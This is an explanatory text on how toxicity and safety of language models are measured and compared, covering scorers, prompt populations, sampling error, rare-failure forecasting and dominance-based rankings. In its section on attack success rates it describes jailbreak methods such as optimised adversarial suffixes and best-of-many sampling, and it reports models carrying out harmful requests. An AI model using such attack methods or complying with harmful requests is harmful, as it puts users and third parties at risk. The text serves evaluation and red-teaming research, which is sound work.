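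Length matters too, since a longer completion has more room for an insult. Gehman and colleagues limited completions to 20 tokens, while Jain and colleagues allowed 512. Jain and colleagues suspect that the smallest BLOOMZ model seemed mild partly because its completions were short, averaging 96 characters compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo's 524. *GLM-130B* (2022), which presents a Chinese-English model, scored only the first complete sentence because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with length.

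### What the threshold discards

In the parcel example, the replies about the driver have twice the total score of the replies about the damaged box, but they add nothing to the toxic fraction or the toxicity probability because none of them scores above 0.49. Both figures would also be the same whether a bot's toxic replies all scored 0.51 or all scored 0.99.

The information lost by applying a threshold matters most when many scores lie near it, because a slight change in the scorer then moves many replies across it. Publishing the toxic fraction at several thresholds would show whether a result depends on the choice of 0.5. The mean score needs no threshold but can hide rare abuse. A measure such as tail value at risk, which averages only the worst scores, hides less of that abuse.

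Most studies also use the threshold to split the prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups, which they report separately using labels from 2020. By 2023, retraining of the scorer had made many of those labels outdated. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts, the old models looked worse, especially on toxic prompts, because the mild prompts were no longer in that group. A study that rescores the completions but keeps the old prompt labels makes its models look safer than consistent scoring would.

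### Scoring the completion with or without the prompt

Suppose the prompt is "The family that moved in next door belongs" and the model adds "in a zoo, behind bars." Together, they compare a family to animals. Scoring the completion alone misses this, because those words could be about a tiger.

Scoring the prompt and continuation together causes the opposite error when the prompt is rude, because the score reflects the prompt as much as the model's output. If the prompt is "Listen, you worthless idiot, you left" and the model adds "your umbrella here, so I'll bring it round," the whole sentence will probably score high, although every insult was in the prompt. Even a refusal would score high.

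The choice can change a ranking, as it did for Falcon 40B in Nitsure and colleagues' comparison. Joint scoring also has a technical problem with long prompts. Jain and colleagues' prompts average about 400 tokens, or well over 1,000 characters in English. If Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, as Talas and Hutchings found, a joint score for such a prompt would include none of the completion.

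A person or an LLM judge can avoid both errors by reading the prompt and rating only what the completion adds. A tester who has to use a tool like Perspective can report both scores and read the completions where the scores disagree.

### Results on instruction-tuned models

The models in the 2020 study were base models, trained only to predict text. Developers now usually train a base model further to follow instructions, and the result is an "instruct" or "chat" model. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared both kinds on sentence openings from DecodingTrust, another test collection. (This is not the Zhang of IHEval.) These are the toxicity probabilities for the two models they tested in both versions:

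| Model | Toxic prompts, base | Toxic prompts, instruct | Non-toxic prompts, base | Non-toxic prompts, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |

Further training evidently helped, much more on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. But Zhang and colleagues describe their statistics incorrectly. They define expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach, and toxicity probability as its average score, written as a percentage. By those definitions, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on toxic prompts (0.9875) would be higher than its highest score (0.84), which is impossible.

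The percentages look like shares of prompts rather than average scores. All seven of the paper's figures for non-toxic prompts correspond to whole numbers out of 1,200 (20.33% is 244 and 2.58% is 31), which would hardly ever happen with average scores. The calculations therefore probably followed the original definitions, even though the paper's text departs from them. The paper doesn't state how many completions each prompt received. Llama's 2.58% is the rate per reply if each prompt received one completion, but if each received 25, the rate per reply could be as low as 0.1%.

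Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, sampled 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured toxicity as the share of replies scoring at least 0.5. They then gave five chat models the same prompts with an instruction to summarise them. The last column below comes from HarmBench, which tests whether models carry out harmful requests.

| Model | Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Same, when summarising | Harmful requests carried out |
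|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.9% | 24.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.9% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.5% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 3.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% |

On non-toxic prompts, no model's rate exceeded 2% in either task. There were only about 220 toxic prompts, so Llama 2's fall from 5.9% to 3.6% is a difference of five replies and may be due to chance. The other four changes were increases, and they are too large to be due to chance.

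Gugg and colleagues see the increases as evidence of a blind spot in single-task tests. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but the increases are weaker evidence that the models became less safe. The instruction asked for the core intent of the input "without adding, omitting or rephrasing" anything. A summary that follows this instruction has to repeat any insult it summarizes, so some of the increase comes from models doing what they were told.

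The two studies also report very different toxicity figures for Mistral 7B Instruct on toxic prompts, 79% in one and 6% in the other, although both used Perspective. DecodingTrust's toxic prompts are meant to elicit toxic output, and extra completions may have added to the gap. Another dataset, ToxiGen, consists of machine-written statements about groups of people, and many of the statements are hateful without using slurs. Gugg and colleagues counted at most 1.5% of replies to its hateful statements as toxic. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, used a different scorer and counted 34% to 40% for four other instruct models. A toxicity rate on ToxiGen therefore means little without the scorer and the procedure.

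Zhang, Jiang and Zou also report a "max toxic value", which is the single highest score in the whole test. Despite the similar name, it is different from expected maximum toxicity. Their method for reducing toxicity cut Llama 3.2 3B's share of toxic replies from 33.7% to 8.0%, but the max toxic value fell only from 94.4% to 90.2%, since one bad reply among thousands is enough to keep it high.

Researchers still use the 20-token completions too. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) scores them with Detoxify and reports the mean score, so its results aren't comparable with any toxicity probability. All these studies test models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how often the leading models of 2026 write toxic text.

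### Sentence completion and chat assistants

Continuing half a sentence is what a base model does. Gehman and colleagues had automatic completion in mind, such as software that suggests the rest of an email. The test is realistic for that product, and *GLaM* warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem.

A chat assistant treats the fragment as a message from someone. It may finish the sentence, ask what the person wants, or object to the language. Zhang and colleagues print one reply in which the assistant finishes an insult and then says it can't engage with that kind of language. A low score may therefore mean only that the assistant didn't continue the fragment, and a high score may mean that it followed the instruction to continue a sentence that was already abusive.

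Question-and-answer tests give the assistant complete requests, but most of them measure something other than toxicity. HarmBench measures how often a model carries out a harmful request, and DoNotAnswer, a set of 939 harmful instructions, measures how often it refuses. A politely worded reply can fail both tests and still pass a toxicity test. In the table above, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 7B Chat have the same toxicity rate of 5.9%, but Mistral carried out 89% of the harmful requests and Llama 2 carried out 3.5%. When Gugg and colleagues ran DoNotAnswer's refusal classifier and Perspective on the same replies, the two agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

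Neither kind of test covers the parcel company's main worry, that its bot will insult a customer who asks an ordinary question. *ToxicChat*, which Liu and colleagues describe, comes closer because it uses real messages to chatbots, but it is designed to test toxicity detectors. The company would do better to give its own customers' messages to the bot, with the system prompt in place, and count the toxic replies. If it collects 25,000 replies, one reply to each of 25,000 messages will usually give a more precise toxic fraction than 25 replies to each of 1,000, because replies to the same message tend to be similar in toxicity.

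## Which prompts the number speaks for

Suppose the parcel company collects 25,000 replies to its customers' messages and finds 25 toxic ones. The rate of 0.1% applies to similar messages in roughly the same proportions. A failure rate describes a prompt population, which is a set of prompts together with how often each kind occurs. This is why the bot in the earlier example had one rate with ordinary customers and another with hired testers.

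### Four sources of prompts

Testers can take prompts from ordinary traffic, use a curated test set, try to provoke failures, or have a language model write the prompts. Ordinary traffic gives the most direct estimate of how often users will get a bad reply, but a model has no traffic before its release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI therefore used ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. They picked random user messages, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies. After the release, they labelled the new model's replies to users in the same way.

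The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25 hateful and 37 harassing replies per 100,000. The actual figures were 39 and 63. These rates are based on OpenAI's content rules, so they aren't toxicity rates. They also leave out business customers, conversations with attachments, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data.

OpenAI's curated Challenging Prompts set consists of real prompts that had already led a model to misbehave. On these prompts, GPT-5.4 wrote hateful replies 5.7% of the time and harassing replies 21.0% of the time, about 150 and 330 times the rates in real traffic, respectively.

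Selecting prompts by past failures can also make progress look faster than it is. A prompt may get into the set because of one unlucky reply. If testers ran the old model on it again, that model would probably do better too.

Hostile testers keep looking for a prompt that works, so their results depend on their skill and the time they have. Results from machine-generated prompts depend on the generator. Liu and colleagues describe how ToxiGen's developers had a language model write statements while a toxicity classifier steered its word choice, which produced hateful text that is hard for classifiers to recognise. The method is cheap and covers many groups of people, but how often each kind of statement appears depends on the procedure, not on how often people type it into a chatbot.

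The choice of prompts can reverse a comparison between real models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues made 27 such comparisons, covering nine kinds of content and three releases. The Challenging Prompts matched the direction of change in real traffic in 16 of them, and the simulation matched it in 20. Among the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts matched the direction in 7 and the simulation in 12.

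The simulation forecast the rates themselves less well. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that it did better than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as the way the model used tools. Using the previous model's conversations instead of the new model's caused errors by a factor of at most about 2.5.

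Outside researchers can't access OpenAI's traffic, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reweighting the same prompts

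If testers know the failure rate for each kind of prompt, they can calculate the overall rate for any mixture:

$$r = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Here $r_g$ is the failure rate on prompts of kind $g$, and $w_g$ is the share of the population that those prompts make up. Suppose the parcel company tests two bots on 5,000 ordinary messages and 5,000 provocations, with these invented results:

| | Bot A | Bot B |
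|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies to ordinary messages | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Toxic replies to provocations | 10% | 4% |
| Whole test (50% provocations) | 5.05% | 2.25% |
| Customer traffic (2% provocations) | 0.30% | 0.57% |

Bot A would write fewer toxic replies to customers, even though bot B looks more than twice as safe in the test. The two would write equally many if 6.25% of messages were provocations. A suits a company that expects provocations to stay near 2% of messages, while B may suit one that expects to attract trolls.

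The company can do this calculation without running the bots again if it recorded each prompt's kind. But reweighting can't give a rate for a kind of prompt that the test left out. It can also make the result less precise. In this example, 98% of the weight falls on the ordinary messages, to which A gave only five toxic replies.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Researchers who test with hostile prompts usually report an attack success rate, which is normally the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is valid only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the test measures those quantities accurately.

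One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported 89% success for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for a rival, GCG, against the same Llama 2 model. GCG adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the prompt, and the researchers generated one reply for each harmful request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged but varies settings such as the temperature. For this method, the researchers generated 392 replies to each request and picked the most harmful. If a request produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 392 replies will be harmful is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%.

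Chouldechova and colleagues then tested sampling alone by sending 160 plain requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In the other study, the best of 17 more elaborate attacks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The judges differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but anyone who claims that an attack is ingenious should first show that it outperforms repeated sampling.

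A judge's errors can break the second condition even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Suppose two systems both give harmful replies half the time, and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. On system A, it detects 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are then

$$0.5(0.76)+0.5(0.16)=46\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5(0.90)+0.5(0.30)=60\%$$

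System B looks clearly worse although the two are equally harmful, and researchers rarely publish the separate error rates that would reveal this.

Some requests labeled harmful may also be harmless. One of the 160 was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" Of the ten requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable ones gets a higher attack success rate, even though it should answer them.

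The published rankings may still be right. Generation Exploitation might beat GCG even if both had 392 attempts. A single harmful reply also shows that a model can produce one, whatever the rate.

### The wording of the prompts

Two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words and get different results. The earlier finding that a system prompt is easier to protect if it tells the model to ignore attempts to override it is one case. Suppose the parcel company writes its length rule in five ways and measures how often each bot follows it (the figures are again invented):

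| Wording | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every reply under 80 words | 95% | 89% |
| Never write 80 words or more | 92% | 88% |
| Replies must be shorter than 80 words | 90% | 88% |
| Use at most 79 words per reply | 73% | 86% |
| Stop before the 80th word | 70% | 84% |
| Average | 84% | 87% |

The company writes its own system prompt, so it can use the first wording and choose bot A. If customers set the limit themselves, the company can't control the wording, and bot B is the better choice if all five wordings are equally common. A benchmark that used only the first wording would not show this difference.

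In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) call for testing models on many paraphrases of each instruction and summarizing the results differently for different users. Running every question in every wording takes a lot of computation. PromptEval (2024) runs only some of the combinations and uses a statistical model to estimate how scores are distributed over all the wordings.

Gugg and colleagues made a larger change to the toxicity tests described in the previous section by having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to be about finance, social media, sports or chemical engineering while keeping their intent. Claude 3 Haiku compared the harmful rewrites with the originals and gave them average quality scores between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5. The rewritten prompts from RealToxicityPrompts led to significantly fewer toxic labels in all four fields, with the largest drops in the technical ones.

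The researchers suggest that technical vocabulary causes Perspective to score toxic text too low. But the models may write more polite text about chemical engineering, or GPT-4o may have softened the insults when it rewrote them. To find out which explanation is right, people would have to rate both sets of prompts and replies without knowing Perspective's scores.

The rewriting didn't affect every test in the same way. On DoNotAnswer, the social media and sports versions led to slightly more harmful replies. For ToxiGen's neutral statements, the paper reports an increase in harmful labels for finance and chemical engineering, but by the paper's own definition, its odds ratio of about 7.2 means a decrease. There were also large differences between models that the average doesn't show. On HarmBench, the field had a moderate to large effect on all five models' results, with the largest effect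 on Mistral 7B.

### Prompts in other languages

PolygloToxicityPrompts (Jain et al.) contains 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, taken from text people had posted on the web. A tester could instead translate one set of English prompts into the other 16 languages. Translation keeps the meaning roughly constant, so a difference in results between languages is more likely to come from the model or the scorer. But translated prompts contain only what English speakers thought to write, so they miss local insults, local targets and the mixing of languages within a sentence.

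Locally written prompts cover those things, but they make it harder to compare languages. A model may be more toxic on Korean web text than on Dutch web text only because the Korean prompts are more provocative. Testers who want to know how a model treats Korean speakers, and whether it treats them worse than Dutch speakers, need both kinds of prompt.

Hu and colleagues combined the two in their Singapore study. The hateful statements came from a local dataset and included local slurs. In one part of the test, the researchers preceded each statement with two sample conversations in which the second speaker answers hatefully. They wrote these samples in English and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The share of hateful replies from SEA-LION, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, rose from 0.3% to 8.8% in English, from 0.9% to 61.5% in Chinese and from 0.1% to 58.4% in Tamil.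 Without the samples, SEA-LION was one of the safest models tested in Tamil.

Their figures without samples also give a real example of reweighting. SeaLLM replied hatefully more often than Mistral 7B in English (2.89% against 0.22%) but less often in Malay (1.20% against 9.74%). If a service received hateful messages in only these two languages, Mistral would be the safer choice as long as fewer than about 24% of them were in Malay, and SeaLLM would be safer above that share.

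### Sampling error

Even when the test prompts come from the right population, they are only a sample of it. If $n$ prompts are independent, each gets one reply, and a share $p$ of the replies fail, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true rate. With 20 failures in 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 1.1% and 2.9%.

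Several completions of the same prompt are not independent. Suppose the company collects 25 replies to each of 1,000 messages, and the bot gives 20 of those messages a toxic reply every time and the other 980 never. The toxicity rate is 2%. Treating the 25,000 replies as independent gives a standard error of 0.09 points. But the extra 24 replies to each message add no information here, so the sample size is effectively 1,000 and the correct standard error is still 0.44 points, five times as large.

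Real bots fall between complete repetition and complete independence. A clustered standard error handles this by treating each prompt as one unit. If $r_i$ is the failure rate on prompt $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average over $N$ prompts with equal numbers of replies, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

The same correction applies to five rewordings of one question or 50 prompts made from one template. Gugg and colleagues used clustered errors when they compared fields.

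Hu and colleagues mark GPT-4o mini's hateful reply rate in Singlish, 0.09%, as significantly higher than its English rate of zero. But 0.09% of 2,314 statements is about two replies. If the model were equally safe in both languages and produced two hateful replies in all, both would be in Singlish about 22% of the time. The researchers ran each test three times at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the runs almost identical. Counting the repeats as separate evidence could make a difference this small wrongly appear significant.

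Giving two models the same prompts makes the comparison between them more precise, because difficult prompts are difficult for both. Suppose bot A fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts and bot B on 25. If the prompts were different, the standard error of the 1.5-point difference would be 0.79 points, and the difference could be due to chance. If they were the same prompts and the bots failed together on 23 of them, A failed alone on 17 and B failed alone on two. McNemar's test, which Gugg and colleagues used to compare tasks, depends only on those two counts, $b$ and $c$:

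$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|17-2|-1)^2}{19} \approx 10.3$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so B is better on this population. Readers can't run this test on benchmarks that publish only each model's total, because the totals don't show which prompts both models failed.

### When the test finds no failures

The standard error formula gives zero if there are no failures, which would mean perfect certainty. A better method is to find the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still be reasonably likely. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

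$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 10 million similar conversations would contain about 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

The bound applies only to similar prompts, so 1,000 clean replies to delivery questions don't limit the failure rate on insults. The company also can't get 1,000 independent trials by asking 40 questions 25 times each. The rule assumes that the scorer detects every toxic reply. If it detects only 60% of them, the bound rises to $3/(0.6\times 1{,}000)$, or 0.5%.

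Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to calculate how well a clean result distinguishes between two failure rates. A clean result on 1,000 prompts is about 154 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.6 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. It is therefore strong evidence that a common failure has become rarer, but almost no evidence of improvement when the failure was already rare.

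Finding only one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. A 0.5% rate would produce between two and three failures on average, and a 1% rate about five.

Kaur also shows why hostile testing can be efficient. Suppose a hypothetical team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed attempt by this team is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% equally well. If the team also broke 90% of safe models, its failure to break a model would be no evidence that the model was safe. To learn its real success rates, a team would have to test its methods on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

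### Forecasting rare failures

A developer that expects a billion conversations can't test a billion prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test by using each prompt's elicitation probability rather than only whether its reply failed. The elicitation probability is the chance that a random reply to the prompt shows the bad behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless if the tester samples one reply, but it is much more likely to produce the behaviour than a prompt with a probability of one in a trillion.

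Small probabilities also add up, as they did for the parcel bot's refund promises. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every test prompt, either by sampling many replies or by reading the model's own probabilities for a particular bad reply.
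2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts that these points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. With this tenfold increase in rarity, the exponent's magnitude falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

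Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A Claude model wrote 100,000 of these requests for each substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

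For most of these tests, the team computed the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas. In a smaller test, the team sampled replies and checked them for keywords. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any prompt would produce the information more than half the time.

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same population, and that the line stays straight beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to a measure closer to toxicity, the probability that a model's reply to a WildChat prompt labeled toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050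 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

They show mathematically that this happens when some rare kind of prompt is much riskier than the rest. If one prompt in 1,000 is of that kind, a sample of 250 will contain none 78% of the time, and the line will then describe only the safer prompts. A sample of 2,050 will contain at least one 87% of the time. The requests that Jones and colleagues used for each substance all came from one model following one instruction, so they probably included fewer rare, high-risk prompts than real messages do. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third, though the model had only 0.6 billion parameters.

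Other researchers make the rare failures happen more often and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, alters a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, then uses its outputs to estimate how likely the unaltered model is to produce harmful ones. A harmful output that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method requires access to the model's weights, so the parcel company couldn't use it with a rented model.

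*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a staged approach. In the parcel company's case, testers might first find the 10% of messages that draw the rudest replies, then search among similar messages for the 10% that draw the rudest replies, and keep repeating this. After five stages, they would reach behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 messages, because $0.1^5 = 0.00001$, without having sampled close to 100,000 messages at random. The result still applies to the population of messages they started with, so a poor choice of population affects every stage.

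Extrapolating from toxicity scores, rather than from the probability of a toxic reply, has another problem. Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that very different toxic texts from Mistral's Nemo model all scored above 0.995. Because the worst replies get nearly the same score, the shape of the curve at the top of the scale reflects the classifier's limit more than the model's behaviour.

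## Comparing models by the whole distribution of their scores

Suppose the parcel company sends four customer messages to two bots and scores each reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better replies:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Bot B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

A and B have the same mean score, and A gives the better reply to three of the four messages. A company that can't accept a reply as bad as A's first one should still choose B. Nitsure and colleagues designed their method for choices like this one. It comes from finance, where an investor may prefer a steady return to a risky one with the same average.

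### First-order dominance

The first step is to sort each bot's scores. The quantile $q_X(p)$ is the lowest score for which at least a share $p$ of bot X's replies score at or below it. For bot A, it is 0.1 up to $p=0.25$, then 0.8 up to $p=0.75$, then 0.9.

Bot X dominates bot Y at first order if

$$q_X(p) \ge q_Y(p) \quad\text{for every } p$$

Model X dominates model Y at first order if, for any cutoff, X has no larger a share of replies at or below it than Y does. If one model dominates another on toxicity, their order is the same at every threshold, so there is no need to argue about whether 0.5 is the right one. Anyone who prefers higher scores would choose the dominant model. Neither A nor B dominates at first order, because A scores lower than B in the worst quarter and higher everywhere else.

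### Second-order dominance and tail value at risk

Second-order dominance compares averages over the worst replies. Let $Q_X(p)$ be the area under the quantile curve up to $p$. Dividing it by $p$ gives the tail value at risk, which is the average score among the worst share $p$ of replies:

$$Q_X(p) = \int_0^p q_X(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad \text{TVaR}_X(p) = \frac{Q_X(p)}{p}$$

X dominates Y at second order if its tail value at risk is at least as high for every $p$. For the two bots:

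| Worst share of replies | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

B is ahead in every row except the last, where the two are equal, so B dominates A at second order. The last row is the ordinary mean, so a bot with a lower mean can never dominate at second order. Any risk-averse person, meaning someone who gains more from improving a bad reply than from improving a good one by the same amount, would prefer B or be indifferent between the two.

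Unlike first-order dominance, this result depends on the scale. Squaring each score would keep the replies in the same order, but A's mean would be 0.525 and B's 0.43, and B would no longer dominate. Second-order dominance is therefore only as meaningful as the distances between scores.

Nitsure and colleagues measured toxicity by the negative logarithm of Perspective's scores so that higher would be better. On that scale, toxicity scores of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by 2.3, while scores of 0.5 and 0.99 differ by only 0.7. Differences among harmless replies can therefore count for more than the difference between a borderline reply and a vicious one.

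### Why mean minus standard deviation can mislead

A simpler way to account for risk is to subtract the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the mean. This gives 0.56 for bot B and 0.33 for bot A, which is a sensible result.

The rule goes wrong when a bot's scores vary because some of its replies are unusually good. Suppose bot C scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and bot D scores 0.5 every time. C never scores lower than D, so it dominates D at both orders. But the 0.9 raises C's mean from 0.5 to 0.6 and its standard deviation from 0 to 0.17, so the rule gives C 0.43 and ranks it below D, which gets 0.50.

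A penalty that counts only shortfalls avoids this. The absolute semideviation is the average amount by which scores fall below the mean, counting higher scores as zero. Subtracting C's semideviation of 0.075 from its mean leaves 0.525, which is more than D's 0.5. Nitsure and colleagues list several such penalties, including some based on tail value at risk, that can never rank a dominated model above the model that dominates it.

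The rankings also conflicted in Nitsure and colleagues' toxicity data. Mean minus standard deviation ranked Llama 2 7B above MPT 30B on Perspective's identity-attack score for completions of non-toxic prompts, but second-order dominance and two rules with shortfall penalties ranked MPT higher. The researchers attribute such conflicts to a long tail of bad scores.

### Measuring how close a model comes to dominating

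Real models seldom dominate each other strictly, because a single quantile in the wrong order is enough to prevent it. The violation ratio measures how far X falls short of dominating Y:

$$\varepsilon_{XY} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(q_Y(p)-q_X(p)\big)_+^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 \big(q_Y(p)-q_X(p)\big)^2\,dp}$$

The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X, and $\varepsilon_{XY}+\varepsilon_{YX}=1$. The second-order version uses $Q$ in place of $q$.

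At first order, A trails B by 0.4 in the worst quarter and leads by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in the other three. A's ratio against B is therefore $0.16/0.22$, or 0.73, and B's ratio against A is 0.27. B comes out ahead because the gaps are squared. Without squaring, the bots would tie, since A's three leads also add up to 0.4.

One can declare that X "almost" dominates Y if the ratio is below some tolerance, but the tolerance is arbitrary. B almost dominates A at a tolerance of 0.4 and doesn't at 0.25, and Nitsure and colleagues tried both. To avoid choosing, they also average each model's ratio over its $k-1$ rivals and rank the models from the lowest average to the highest:

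$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\varepsilon_{ij}$$

They call this relative dominance. It removes the tolerance, but the order of two models can now depend on a third. Suppose X's ratio against Y is 0.4, so Y's against X is 0.6 and X ranks first. Then someone adds a copy of Y that scores slightly lower on everything. X's ratio against the copy is also about 0.4, so its average stays at about 0.4. Y dominates its copy with a ratio of 0, so its average falls to 0.3. Y now ranks first, although neither X's scores nor Y's have changed.

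Such near-copies are common because companies release the same model in several sizes and versions. Three of the five models in the toxicity experiment were different sizes of Llama 2. A buyer who has narrowed the choice to two models can avoid the problem by comparing only those two.

### Combining several metrics into a portfolio

With eight metrics, a model may come first on some and last on others. Nitsure and colleagues combine them into a single score for each reply, which they call a metrics portfolio:

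$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{N} F_i(m_i)^{\lambda_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the reply's score on metric $i$, and $F_i(m_i)$ is the share of all replies, from all the models compared, that score no higher. The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. This pooled normalisation puts every metric on a scale from 0 to 1, so a metric doesn't count for more just because its numerical range is wide.

The weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose one of the parcel bot's replies beats 90% of the pool on courtesy but only 10% on accuracy, while a second reply beats 50% on both. The second reply scores 0.5 whatever the weights. With equal weights, the first reply scores $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}$, or 0.3. With a weight of 0.8 on courtesy, it scores 0.58 and overtakes the second.

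Even equal weights aren't neutral when metrics overlap. The six Perspective scores in the toxicity experiment include toxicity, severe toxicity and insult, so a plain insult counts against a reply several times. But the weights are explicit in the formula, and a company can vary them to see whether its choice of bot changes.

A less obvious drawback of pooled normalisation is that it replaces every score with a position among the replies compared. If all the bots became twice as rude but their replies stayed in the same order, the portfolio scores would not change. The ranking can therefore identify the least toxic bot but can't show whether any of them is fit to use.

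It also hides how bad the worst replies are. On a single metric, the worst 1% of the pool all get values between 0 and 0.01, whether they are mild insults or death threats. The reason for using second-order dominance is its sensitivity to extreme failures, but on the portfolio it averages positions rather than severities, which reduces that sensitivity. A company worried about extreme failures should also compare tail averages of the original scores.

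Nitsure and colleagues also tried combining metrics with the empirical copula, which scores each reply by the share of pooled replies that are worse on every metric. It accounts for how the metrics vary together, but needs more data as the number of metrics grows. On 5,000 samples it took about an hour and a half, compared with less than a second for the weighted product.

### From sampled scores to a ranking

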